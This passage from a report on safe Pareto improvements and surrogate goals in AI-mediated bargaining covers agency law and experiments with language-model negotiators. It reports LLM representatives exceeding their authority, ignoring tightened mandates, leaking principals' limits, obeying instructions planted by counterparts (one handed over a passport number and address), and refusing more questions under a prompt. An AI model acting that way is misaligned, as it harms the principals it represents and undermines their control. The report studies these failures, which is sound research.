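A side can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would not take part. If the counterpart refuses the SPI and insists on 50%, the demands add up to 110% and a real conflict follows. Had the agent known about the refusal, both would have demanded 50% and avoided conflict.

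The merchant does the same thing. His order to resist stands whether or not the bandits bring weapons, so it satisfies participation independence. But if he had known they would bring weapons, he would have ordered the caravan to give in.

The argument for participation independence is that joining the SPI leaves a counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing. Even bandits who face a caravan with orders to resist get −1 with the SPI instead of −2. The condition holds automatically if both sides choose their programs independently, as they do in the theorems of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé.

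Whether an SPI also needs foreknowledge independence is disputed. According to DiGiovanni, some SPI researchers consider it important, but the precise argument for it is less clear. One advantage is that it protects people who never use SPIs. If a developer gives a system the ability to use SPIs, and the system makes the same demands it would have made without that ability, it will not start new conflicts with counterparts that refuse to use them. The caravan example provides another reason. Participation independence makes it worthwhile for the bandits to join once the merchant has given his orders, but does not protect them from orders he gave because he expected them to join. Ensuring that the bandits are no worse off than in a world without SPIs requires something closer to foreknowledge independence.

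The main reason to doubt that foreknowledge independence is necessary is that a counterpart only has to decide whether to join, and it may do so if joining is better than refusing, even if it regrets that SPIs exist. The condition may also be harder to satisfy, because it depends on what a side would have demanded with different beliefs. DiGiovanni suggests that satisfying it may require developers to plan the order of decisions. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands has something to lose from the harmless threat, so it has a reason not to demand too much. Someone who sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will absorb any threats, has nothing to lose.

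A representative can satisfy participation independence on its own by fixing its demands before it learns whether the counterpart will join. Foreknowledge independence also depends on the principal. If the founder knows that her representative tends to find harmless substitutes for lawsuits, she may instruct it to demand more, and it cannot easily determine what her instructions would have been without that knowledge.

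### The justification gap

An SPI might preserve demands perfectly and still not be the best choice for a principal. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, an SPI improves on the ordinary instruction to play the original game as well as possible. But other departures from that instruction might be even better for the principal. Oesterheld calls this possibility the gap in the justification for SPIs.

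In the Demand Game, Aliceland's parliament could publicly order Alice to demand the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia does. If Bob sees the order and cannot change it, his best reply is to refrain, and Aliceland gets 2. Under the SPI, Aliceland gets 2 only if Alice would have won the desert without it. The order is risky, since Bobbesia might give Bob the same order or refuse to give in, but the definition of an SPI does not imply that Aliceland should prefer the SPI to the order.

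The SPI may also make other departures more attractive. Suppose the two commissions play the unarmed game and treat a clash as if it were war. Aliceland's parliament knows that a clash is harmless, so it would gain by secretly telling Alice always to demand. Bobbesia has the same incentive, and if both act on it, neither can win the desert.

Oesterheld stresses one way to close the gap, which is that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before it decides whether to make other commitments. It then treats the harmless threat as serious when it makes them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé aim for another way, which is to find a change that improves on any plan the sides might have chosen, instead of on one default. An order to demand the desert would then be one more plan for the SPI to improve on.

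By the time a representative acts unprompted, it usually can't put the decisions in the right order, because its principal has already given instructions and perhaps made promises to others. It also can't defend its choice just by telling the founder that she would otherwise have had a lawsuit. She can accept that the retired judge was better than the lawsuit and still ask whether a firmer threat, or another week of talks, would have got her more than either.

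### When only one side knows what a threat would cost

Surrogate goals face a further problem if the sides do not know each other's costs. The company in the earlier example had to make the threat to burn $100 only a dollar more attractive than the threat of hostile advertisements. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that such a small concession may not be enough if the rival has private information. For example, if the rival can get the same advertisements for $60 through a friend at a newspaper, it will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten to run them.

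The company could make the harmless threat much more attractive, to allow for costs that it cannot see. But it then gives the rival more bargaining power than necessary whenever a smaller concession would have worked. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let θ_O be the rival's payoff from carrying out a threat against the company's original goal, and θ_S its payoff from carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal. Only the rival knows these numbers, and it threatens the surrogate goal if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If the real threat would do damage *T* and the rival would carry it out with probability *p*, the surrogate goal saves the company, on average,

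*p* × *T* × P(θ_S > θ_O).

Against this, a threat that costs the rival less lets it extract more. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution to estimate how much more. For a fully credible threat, every dollar off the rival's cost of carrying it out raises the company's concession by 50 cents. The expected loss is therefore

α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2,

where α is the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1.

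In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat is better for the rival by μ on average. The formulas then give these results for a fully credible threat:

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (μ) | Chance that the rival uses it | Company's expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
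| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Raising μ from 2 to 3 deflects only another 6% of threats and adds another 0.48 to the company's loss, so it is worthwhile only if the expected damage, *p* × *T*, is more than about 7.8. Baumann concludes that the company cannot make its loss arbitrarily small and still be confident of deflecting the threat. For some values of *T*, *p* and α, no surrogate goal is worth having, although one may still be worthwhile if the real threat would be catastrophic.

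With private information, a surrogate goal works more like insurance than like a safe Pareto improvement. The company accepts a worse bargaining position to reduce the chance of disaster, and in some cases it will concede more and get nothing in return. A representative that adopts a surrogate goal without instruction has to decide how much of its principal's money to spend on this protection.

Private information can also lead a representative to reject an SPI that would help its principal. Kovařík notes that a side that expects to negotiate again may refuse a good SPI so that the other side will think it must make a better offer next time. Schelling describes the same incentive in car insurance, where the company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

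### Would secrecy help?

An SPI that nobody expected cannot have influenced earlier demands. If the two representatives think of the retired judge only after the talks have failed, both companies chose their demands expecting failure to lead to a lawsuit costing three million dollars. This case is close to Kovařík's story of the fairy and is the most favourable one for unprompted adoption.

It is also hard to repeat, because once the companies have used the judge, they may expect to use him again, and so may anyone who hears about it. If thousands of principals use copies of the same representative, they can all learn something from one such deal about how the others' representatives behave. A developer that trains a system to look for SPIs therefore creates a policy that other people will probably discover. Some may then bargain harder with every principal that uses the system, including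 principals that never wanted an SPI. DiGiovanni notes that even counterparts that refuse SPIs might do this, if they base their demands on whether the other side uses SPIs and ignore how it uses them.

Keeping the policy secret would prevent a counterpart from exploiting it, but would also rule out many of the most useful SPIs. Aliceland cannot safely disarm unless each country can see that the other's instructions are conditional on its own. A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener knows about it and believes it is real. Baumann adds that observers usually learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does. An agent that often takes trouble to avoid death obviously wants to live, but a good surrogate goal should require no sacrifice in ordinary life, so observers see little evidence of it. His preferred solution is to build AI systems whose goals are transparent to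 everyone.

A secret policy could still produce an offer after talks have failed, as with the retired judge, but the secrecy might cost one of the principals money. Suppose both companies' representatives would choose the judge over a lawsuit, but neither company knows this. The other company agrees to pay the founder two million dollars because it fears losing four million in court. If its own representative had told it about the judge, it could have refused and paid about one million before the judge instead.

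The founder gains a million from the same silence, so her representative may have a reason to keep the policy secret from the other company, but it has much less reason to keep it secret from her. A founder who does not know about the policy cannot forbid it, and she might accept a poor offer in some later dispute for fear of a lawsuit that would never happen. But if her representative keeps her fully informed, it cannot guarantee that she won't raise her demands in response.

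Secrecy also conflicts with maintaining a reputation for firmness. Schelling argues that a negotiator who stakes a reputation on standing firm needs other people to see both the first offer and the final result. If the founder publicly says that her representative will always sue, but it quietly takes the dispute to a private judge, her threat works only until someone finds out. Schelling warns that a concession can make an earlier commitment look like a fraud and leave the opponent sceptical of new ones. The founder might then lose more in later negotiations than she saved by avoiding the lawsuit.

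An open policy can avoid some of these losses if the principals limit their freedom to exploit it. Kovařík suggests that they might commit not to change a representative's policy for a set period. If the merchant has ordered his caravan to give in and cannot change the order for a year, the bandits can leave their weapons at home, and each side gets 4. Kovařík also suggests side payments to whichever side would otherwise lose. If the caravan resists unarmed bandits, the merchant could pay them 4 out of his 9. They would then get 3, as they do under default play, and he would get 5. Both arrangements need the merchant's agreement, because he gives the caravan its orders and would make the payment.

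## Whether the other side can rely on an unauthorised agreement

Suppose the two representatives send the patent dispute to the retired judge without asking their principals, and the judge rules against the founder. She can then say that her representative had no authority to hire a judge, and take the other company to court. She would have had no reason to object if the judge had ruled for her. The other company can foresee this, so it has to consider beforehand whether a ruling in its favour would hold.

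Most SPIs work only if the side that does badly under the replacement honours it anyway. Two states could avoid a war over a fortress by tossing a coin weighted to match their chances of winning, but the loser would still have to hand over the fortress. The political scientist Powell (2006) argues that states, with no authority above them, may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement and may have incentives to renege. A principal can break an agreement it authorised too, but if it gave no authorisation, it has an excuse that a court or an ally might accept.

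### A mock war

The following example is original to this report. Two countries are about to fight over an island worth 10 to each. A war would do damage worth 4 to each side, and each has an even chance of winning. Their representatives agree to simulate the war instead and give the island to the simulated winner.

| | Winner | Loser | Average for each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war | 6 | −4 | 1 |
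| Mock war that both sides honour | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The loser of the mock war can honour the result and get 0, or repudiate it and fight. If the simulation doesn't help predict who would win a real war, the loser still has an even chance of winning one. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 on average, so the loser repudiates. Both countries can work this out in advance, and each expects 1, as if they had never run the simulation. But if the simulation always correctly predicts the winner of a real war, the loser would get −4 from fighting. It therefore honours the result, and each country is 4 better off than if they had fought.

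Only the accurate simulation is an SPI. It gives 10 to the country that would have got 6, and 0 to the country that would have got −4. If the mock war's winner is instead drawn afresh, the country that would have won the real war may lose the mock one and get 0 instead of 6, even if everyone keeps the agreement. The average of 5 makes such a mock war attractive beforehand, but it isn't safe. In this example, the loser has a reason to honour the SPI because the mock result matches the real one, which is also what makes the SPI safe.

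An agreement can hold even if it isn't safe. If the simulation picks the real winner with probability *q*, the side that loses the simulation expects 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 6 − 10*q* from fighting, so it honours the result if *q* is at least 60%. An agreement based on a simulation that is right 80% of the time would therefore hold, although it would give the island to the wrong country one time in five. Agreements are also more likely to hold when war is more destructive. If fighting did damage worth 6 to each side, the loser would honour even a coin toss, because it would expect −1 from a real war.

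A principal can also repudiate a safe agreement. An SPI is safe relative to default play, but a principal deciding whether to repudiate it compares it with what is possible now that the other side has relied on it. In the Demand Game, Aliceland gets 5 if it sends an army after Bobbesia has left its own at home, more than it could get from any outcome of default play. An SPI is therefore sure to be self-enforcing only if repudiating it puts both sides back where default play would have left them. Even then, the loser of the mock war might threaten to fight unless the winner compensates it. The winner might agree because it would lose 4 in a war, although the loser would also lose 4 by carrying out the threat.

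Doubts about a representative's authority can do harm before anyone repudiates the agreement. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom argue that where enforcement is weak, even a country that only wants security may attack because it fears that its opponent will strike first or become too powerful. A country that wins the mock war but doubts that the loser's representative had authority to make the agreement may have the same fear.

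### Apparent authority

The law gives some protection to people who deal with an agent that has exceeded its instructions. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has *apparent authority* when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Actual authority depends instead on what the agent reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains. Suppose the founder tells the other company that her representative will handle every aspect of the dispute, but privately forbids the representative to use a private judge. The representative has no actual authority to use one, but the other company may still be able to hold the founder to the verdict.

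A representative cannot create this protection by vouching for itself. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, covers the related question of whether someone is an agent at all. It requires that the principal caused the other side to believe that the person was an agent, and that the other side reasonably relied on that belief to its detriment.

Under section 2.05, a principal can also be liable to others if she knows that they wrongly believe a deal is on her account and may act on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to correct it. Revoking the agent's authority in private isn't enough to end apparent authority, which under section 3.11 continues for as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent still has authority.

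Kleinberger (2011) notes that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. A court might therefore treat an AI representative's signature as the company's own, and the company might then be unable to defend itself by arguing that the AI lacked authority.

### When the counterpart can read the instructions

Many SPIs, including the one for the Demand Game, depend on each side being able to read the other's instructions. But a counterpart that can read the instructions may also see that they do not authorise the deal. DeMott notes in *Ratification* that a third party who knows an agent lacks actual authority cannot rely on apparent authority. Transparency meant to reassure the counterpart could therefore remove this legal protection.

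This inference clearly holds for a prohibition. If the other company has read "do not put this dispute before a private judge", it cannot reasonably believe the representative may do so.

A vaguer instruction, such as "make whatever demands you think best", might lead the other company to believe that the representative may hire the judge. If that reading is reasonable, the representative can reasonably believe the same thing, so it probably has actual authority. Apparent authority therefore rarely adds anything when both are reading the same words. It can still help if the founder has told the other company something that her representative never heard, such as that she will accept any neutral verdict.

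Reading a representative's code also may not reveal its mandate. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principals submit the programs themselves, so a program that adopts an SPI is evidence of what its principal has agreed to. When a representative adopts one unprompted, its code may prove that it will honour the verdict without showing whether the founder will, since she can replace the representative the next morning. The other company could answer that choosing a system publicly known to use private judges was a sign of her consent. That argument is fair if she knew about the policy, but weak if the developer added it in an update she never read.

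The other company might try to keep its protection by not looking at the instructions. A court could doubt that this deliberate ignorance was reasonable, and the company could not check the conditions that make the SPI safe. So a counterpart that needs transparency to trust the representative's conduct generally should not count on apparent authority to bind the principal.

### Ratification

A principal can also authorise an act after the agent has done it. Section 4.01, in a passage the American Law Institute quotes, defines *ratification* as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised. The founder could ratify the agreement to use the judge, and it would then bind her from the date it was made.

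To ratify an agreement, the principal has to know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott describes a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that the state bar runs for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court held that keeping it did not clearly amount to ratification, because he had signed nothing to that effect.

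Approval need not be explicit, though. Under a Georgia statute in Justia's *2020 Georgia Code* (2020), a principal can ratify by silence and cannot later revoke the ratification.

The main difficulty for a counterpart is that the principal can wait to see how things turn out before deciding whether to ratify. DeMott compares this power to a financial option. Suppose that one country has authorised the mock war, the other has not, and the simulation is a fresh draw. The second country's government ratifies if it wins the simulation and fights a real war if it loses.

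| Result of the mock war | What happens | Country that authorised it | Country that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authorising country loses | The other ratifies and takes the island | 0 | 10 |
| The authorising country wins | The other repudiates and fights | 1 on average | 1 on average |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The country that authorised the mock war gets less than the payoff of 1 it would have got from a real war. It should refuse the mock war, although both countries would gain from one that bound them equally.

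Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways. In the United States, the third party can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies, apparently even if it knew the representative lacked authority. English law gives it no such right, because ratification takes effect from the date of the original agreement, before the attempt to withdraw. In Germany, the third party can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. Most systems also stop a principal from ratifying only the parts of a deal it likes.

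A right to withdraw makes the two sides more equal, but the loser can still escape the verdict. The other company can withdraw before the founder ratifies, and the founder can decline to ratify. A better protection is the American rule that ratification has no effect once changed circumstances would make it unfair to the third party. A court might well apply this rule to a founder who waited for the verdict before ratifying. That would protect the other company from losing to her, but it wouldn't oblige her to accept a loss.

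### Promises that others can check

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers *ex post verifiable* commitments, promises whose breach the other players or an outside observer can detect by watching the game. Courts can enforce such promises as contracts, and a player who breaks one can lose a good reputation. The paper argues that such verifiability is close to necessary for any outside enforcement, and examines three ways of using it.

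| Commitment | What the players must do | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Give up certain actions, alone or on condition that others do too | Whether anyone took a forbidden action |
| Token game | Declare symbolic moves at the same time, then carry out the agreed result | Whether the real actions match the declared moves |
| Default remapping | Prove what they would have done by default, then act on an agreed function of it | Whether the real actions match the proven default |

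The players of a token game can use cryptography to seal each move until both have been submitted, instead of turning over pieces of paper. If the agreed result involves a lottery, they can run it with public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss, so that nobody can fake the outcome.

These methods exclude SPIs that depend on artificial scores or surrogate goals. Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has sent an army, but not whether Alice really treats an unarmed clash as worth −3.

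The restriction matters because neither disarmament nor a token game provides an SPI in the Demand Game. When one country wins the desert, the payoffs are 2 and 0. Their total is the highest in the game, so neither payoff can rise unless the other falls. An SPI must therefore leave both unchanged, and a rescaling that does so also leaves the war payoff at −3.

Default remapping does work. If both countries can prove that they would have gone to war, they can carry out an unarmed quarrel instead. When all players can prove their defaults, an SPI exists whenever default play might lead to an outcome for which some available alternative is better for one player and worse for none. The paper acknowledges that provable defaults are a strong assumption. One of its examples is a player known to be planning to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. The robot that gives up stealing could use the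 same method without artificial scores, by promising not to steal and to choose whichever project it would have chosen if it were going to steal.

Verifiable promises reduce the need to inspect a representative. With a token game, Bobbesia does not need to know how Alice reasons or what she is trying to achieve, and the principals could play the game themselves. With default remapping, Bobbesia still needs proof of what Alice would have done. In every case, it must also know that the promise binds Aliceland, since a court will not enforce a contract that Aliceland never made.

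In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game Chicken with Concede, if only Player 2 writes "Dare", Player 2 concedes in the real game and relies on Player 1 to pay it 5 afterwards. If Player 1 refuses to pay because its representative had no authority, Player 2 gets 0 instead of the 5 it would have got from default play. Everyone can see that Player 1 has not paid, but they may disagree about whether it ever promised to. A short signed statement from Player 1 would have protected Player 2 better than complete access to the representative's code.

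### Approval, irrevocable commitments and reputation

The simplest remedy is to make the agreement conditional on the approval of both principals. The two representatives settle the terms of the mock war, which take effect only when both governments have signed. Both must sign before the simulation runs, because the loser would otherwise withhold its signature. A deadline, after which silence counts as refusal, stops either side from keeping the other waiting. Seeking approval causes delay, which could be serious if armies are already moving, and the principals may reopen the choice between SPIs or raise their demands. It also means that the representatives are only proposing an SPI, not adopting one without instruction.

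Representatives that cannot wait could use technical means to make the agreement irrevocable. For example, before the players of Chicken with Concede write anything down, Player 1's representative could deposit 5 with a program that automatically pays Player 2 if the result requires it. The two countries could give control of the island's port to a system that admits only the winner of the mock war. Neither side would then need to trust the other's principal, because that principal could no longer decide whether to honour the agreement.

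But this lets the counterpart rely on the agreement by taking the decision away from the principal. The law allows something similar only if the principal takes part. A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, but section 3.12 of the Restatement recognises a "power given as security", which can survive an attempt to revoke it. A lender might hold such a power over a borrower's property. The person whose legal relations the power affects must create it, so a representative that locks up its principal's money without being asked is making a decision that the law leaves to the principal.

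A representative that needs to lock its principal into an agreement should check again whether the change is really safe. In the mock war, if the simulation is accurate, the loser honours the result without a lock. If the simulation is a fresh draw, a lock raises each side's average from 1 to 5, but it may also hold a country to 0 when that country would have won the real war and got 6. A change that needs a lock can still be safe. The parliaments' SPI in the Demand Game, with its unarmed actions and artificial scores, is safe even though either country could gain by breaking it. Locks also have practical limits. A court might order the return of money that the representative had no right to deposit, a program cannot stop an army, and a faulty simulation would be as binding as a good one.

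A principal with a record of backing its representative can still refuse to honour an agreement, but it has more to lose by refusing. Suppose the two countries expect further disputes like the one over the island, and that a country that repudiates one mock war will have to fight real wars from then on. By repudiating a fresh draw, the loser gains 1 now but loses an average of 4 in every later dispute. If the chance that another dispute will follow is always more than one in five, the loser does better to honour the result.

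In such a record, the principal's behaviour after losing is what counts. Paying up after two unfavourable verdicts is much stronger evidence of a founder's reliability than accepting ten favourable ones. A long enough record may also mean that the next agreement is legally authorised. DeMott notes that if a principal knew of similar acts in the past and let them stand, this can help to show that the agent had actual authority for the next one.

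Reputation matters most where no shared rules bind the principals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI agents that share one organisation's governance, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with agreed rules could require every member to honour whatever its representative signs. In an open environment, the counterpart may have only the principal's record of keeping agreements to rely on. A principal can spend years building a good record on small disputes, then abandon it when a verdict costs more than its reputation is worth.

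## How language-model representatives behave in tests

Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry out an SPI accurately and whether they keep to their mandates. A counterpart cannot judge either of these things about a representative from its principal's record of keeping or breaking agreements.

### Teaching a model to take a harmless threat seriously

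In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on SPIs. They tried to give models the surrogate goal from the advertising example, so that a model would respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to spend the same money on hurting its principal.

The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its online directory. The *default threat* is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. The *surrogate threat* is to burn the same amount of ScamCo's own money. A *pointless threat*, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, affects neither David's interests nor the surrogate goal. The model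 can only give in or refuse. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the scenarios, and the researchers filtered and corrected them by hand.

The models first needed a default way of responding to threats that was worth copying. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial because a model that always refuses already treats all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training text, where a character who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves usually has some reason to expect the threat to work. They therefore wrote instructions that made the responses more varied and told the models to refuse pointless threats. Because the researchers partly created this default behavior themselves, the results measure how faithfully a model copies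 it, not whether it is a sensible way to bargain.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses. They compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat when it had the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the default threat when it didn't. They measured error as the squared difference between these two rates, averaged over the scenarios. A model that gave in to the threat of rumours 60% of the time and to the threat of burning 40% of the time would have an error of 0.2² = 0.04 on David's scenario. An average error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

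Twenty samples give a noisy estimate. If a model gave in to each of the two threats exactly half the time, chance alone would produce an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this noise, and the corrected estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true error is very small.

The tests compared three main ways to give a model the surrogate goal. The simplest is a prompt that explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt this one, and gives examples of how to distinguish the kinds of threat.

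Another method is *fine-tuning*, training a model further on chosen examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In two of their three main versions, they paired each surrogate threat with responses to the matching default threat, so the model learned to answer a threat about burning money with reasoning about rumours. This worked surprisingly well, though they had expected the mismatch might confuse the model. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own earlier responses than from those of the stronger GPT-4, even though the researchers had adjusted the mix of GPT-4's responses to match how often GPT-3.5 gave in.

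The last method splits the work between separate prompts:

1. *Detect.* The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. *Translate.* If it does, the model rewrites the surrogate threat as the default threat that the rival would otherwise have made.
3. *Respond.* In a fresh context that need not mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat. If it detected no surrogate threat, it responds to the original text.

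In David's case, the model that makes the decision reads only about rumours. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to do the translating.

### Accuracy and side effects

A surrogate goal should change only the response to surrogate threats. To check this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as those in which a bush fire is "threatening" a house full of cash. They also tested the model on default threats, pointless threats, and standard sets of questions on knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.

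| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Responses to default threats | Average change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, model reasons before answering | Much worse than the other methods | Clearly altered | A little over 5 points |
| Simple prompt, model answers at once | Much worse than the other methods | Clearly altered | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | Almost unchanged | About 9 points |
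| Three steps | Close second | Almost unchanged | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column bears on the earlier worry that a representative with a lasting aversion to burning money might spend its principal's money to stop a stranger from burning his own. However, it doesn't show whether the models became more or less eager to prevent burning. Fine-tuning matched the threats best, but where no threat existed it changed the model's behaviour more than the three steps did. (The 9 points are for fine-tuned models that also received the simple prompt.) The three-step method has few side effects because, when the model detects no surrogate threat, it handles the scenario exactly as it would have without the surrogate goal.

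The simple prompt's side effects also varied by model. It made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score much worse on the standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. It had no such effect on GPT-4's scores, but made GPT-4 refuse far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements of opinion. Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on standard test scores.

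The three-step method also has weaknesses. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the researchers got usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. If the detection step misses a surrogate threat, the model receives a threat to burn money together with an instruction to refuse pointless threats, so it will probably refuse this one. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats until the researchers clarified the prompt.

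### Why it matters that the model knows

Oesterheld and colleagues separate the prompts partly because they worry that a model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat may be less inclined to give in, since it can see that its principal won't be harmed if the rival carries out the threat. They did not measure this effect separately, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation of the simple prompt's poor results. Talk of surrogate goals might also make the model write like a game-theory textbook, which could change its decision for no good reason.

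Extra resistance to the burning threat would break the SPI. Suppose ScamCo wants $500 for the listing and either threat would cost it $100 to carry out. If the model gives in to the rumour threat 60% of the time, ScamCo can expect 0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × $100 = $260 from making that threat. If the model gives in to the burning threat only 40% of the time, ScamCo can expect 0.4 × $500 − 0.6 × $100 = $140. If ScamCo knows this, it will threaten the rumours, and David gets no protection. If it trusts the surrogate goal and threatens to burn its money, it expects $120 less than under default play, so the change is not a safe Pareto improvement. The opposite error is no better for David, because if the model gives in to the burning threat 70% of the time, he pays ScamCo more often than under default play.

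Even a perfect score in these experiments would not make the change safe in the strict sense. A model that gives in to both threats 60% of the time scores perfectly, but if it decides afresh each time, it may pay the $500 when it would have refused under default play. David is then worse off if the rumours would have cost him only $300. The mock war that draws a new winner has the same problem, unlike the accurate one. In the three-step method, making the model respond without randomness would remove the problem, provided that the translation reproduced the default threat exactly.

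### How far the results carry over

Oesterheld and colleagues published their results in April 2026 but did the fine-tuning two years earlier, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old. A newer model might follow the simple prompt much more accurately, but it might also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat is harmless, so its errors wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

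Real bargaining also offers more choices than giving in or refusing. A company facing hostile advertisements could respond with a positive campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat may also involve a third party that the harmless one doesn't. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers could measure how much a rival extracts with each kind of threat, instead of comparing the responses one by one.

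The researchers told the models which goal to adopt, in their prompts or through training, so the experiments test whether models can apply a surrogate goal, not whether they would adopt one unprompted. The results are still relevant to unprompted adoption. A principal or developer can set up the three steps, or fine-tune a model, before bargaining starts, but a representative that thinks of a surrogate goal during a negotiation has to apply it while knowing exactly why the new threat is harmless. That situation is closest to the simple prompt, the least accurate of the methods. A representative that can start a fresh copy of itself might do better by giving the copy only the translated threat, but it would then be delegating its principal's decision again, which may require separate authorization.

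### Ask first, or sign?

A representative that carries out an SPI perfectly may still have no right to adopt it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether models respect their mandates when they negotiate for a person over things like refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, checks the record of each negotiation against five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to actual authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence.

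In each negotiation, the representative receives a mandate with two limits. For example, a representative seeking compensation for a customer's faulty product might be free to accept $200 or more on its own, but have to ask her about any offer between $150 and $200 and refuse anything below $150. In 28% of the situations, the representative must also ask before sharing certain documents. A simulated principal answers at once, so asking uses only one of the representative's ten turns. In 30% of the situations, the principal raises their demands partway through.

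Liu wrote 252 such situations and ran each with seven versions of the counterpart, for 1,764 scenarios. One version is cooperative, and the others make low offers, stonewall, try to extract secrets, invent deadlines, invent legal limits, or put instructions to the representative in their messages. The counterpart's offers follow fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent. If the representative reveals the lowest sum its principal would accept, the counterpart offers that sum and won't go higher.

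Liu tested 17 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 of the scenarios. A negotiation counts as a success if the representative breaches none of the first three duties and either reaches an agreement within the mandate or, where no such agreement is possible, ends without an agreement. The table shows results for some of the models and, for comparison, two simple rule-following programs.

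| Representative | Success | Exceeded its authority | Agreed below the limit | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 2% | 1% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 13% | 3% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25% | 23% | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 9% | 26% | 2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 20% | 3% | 80% |
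| Program that accepts the first offer | 0% | 1% | 99% | 100% |

The third column shows breaches of authority, in which the representative made an agreement it should have asked about or shared a protected document without asking. These occurred in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Even the most successful model exceeded its authority in one negotiation out of ten, and it could have avoided each breach by asking a single question.

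A representative with a low figure in that column isn't necessarily trustworthy. The program that accepts the first offer almost never exceeds its authority in this sense, because nearly all its agreements are so bad that they breach the duty of loyalty instead. Granite-4.2-30B was the most obedient of the models but revealed its principal's limit to the counterpart in nearly half of its negotiations. Across all the models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

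Of the agreements that the models reached after the principal had tightened the mandate, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. This suggests that representatives may not reliably comply when a principal withdraws permission for SPIs after bargaining has begun.

Planted instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points on average, more than any other tactic that changed only the counterpart's words. Individual models obeyed them in 5% to 57% of cases. In one case, the counterpart claimed that an automated compliance check required the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. A counterpart could use the same trick to pass off a one-sided deal as an SPI. A representative that looks for SPIs without instruction would have to check such claims itself, without its principal checking them first.

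Liu also tried some remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Giving the model a checklist of its duties did not significantly change its success rate. Ordinary code that checked binding actions before they took effect prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, although it could not stop the model from revealing secrets. Such code can enforce a mandate made up of numbers and lists of documents, but it cannot easily determine whether "get the best terms you can" covers a private judge.

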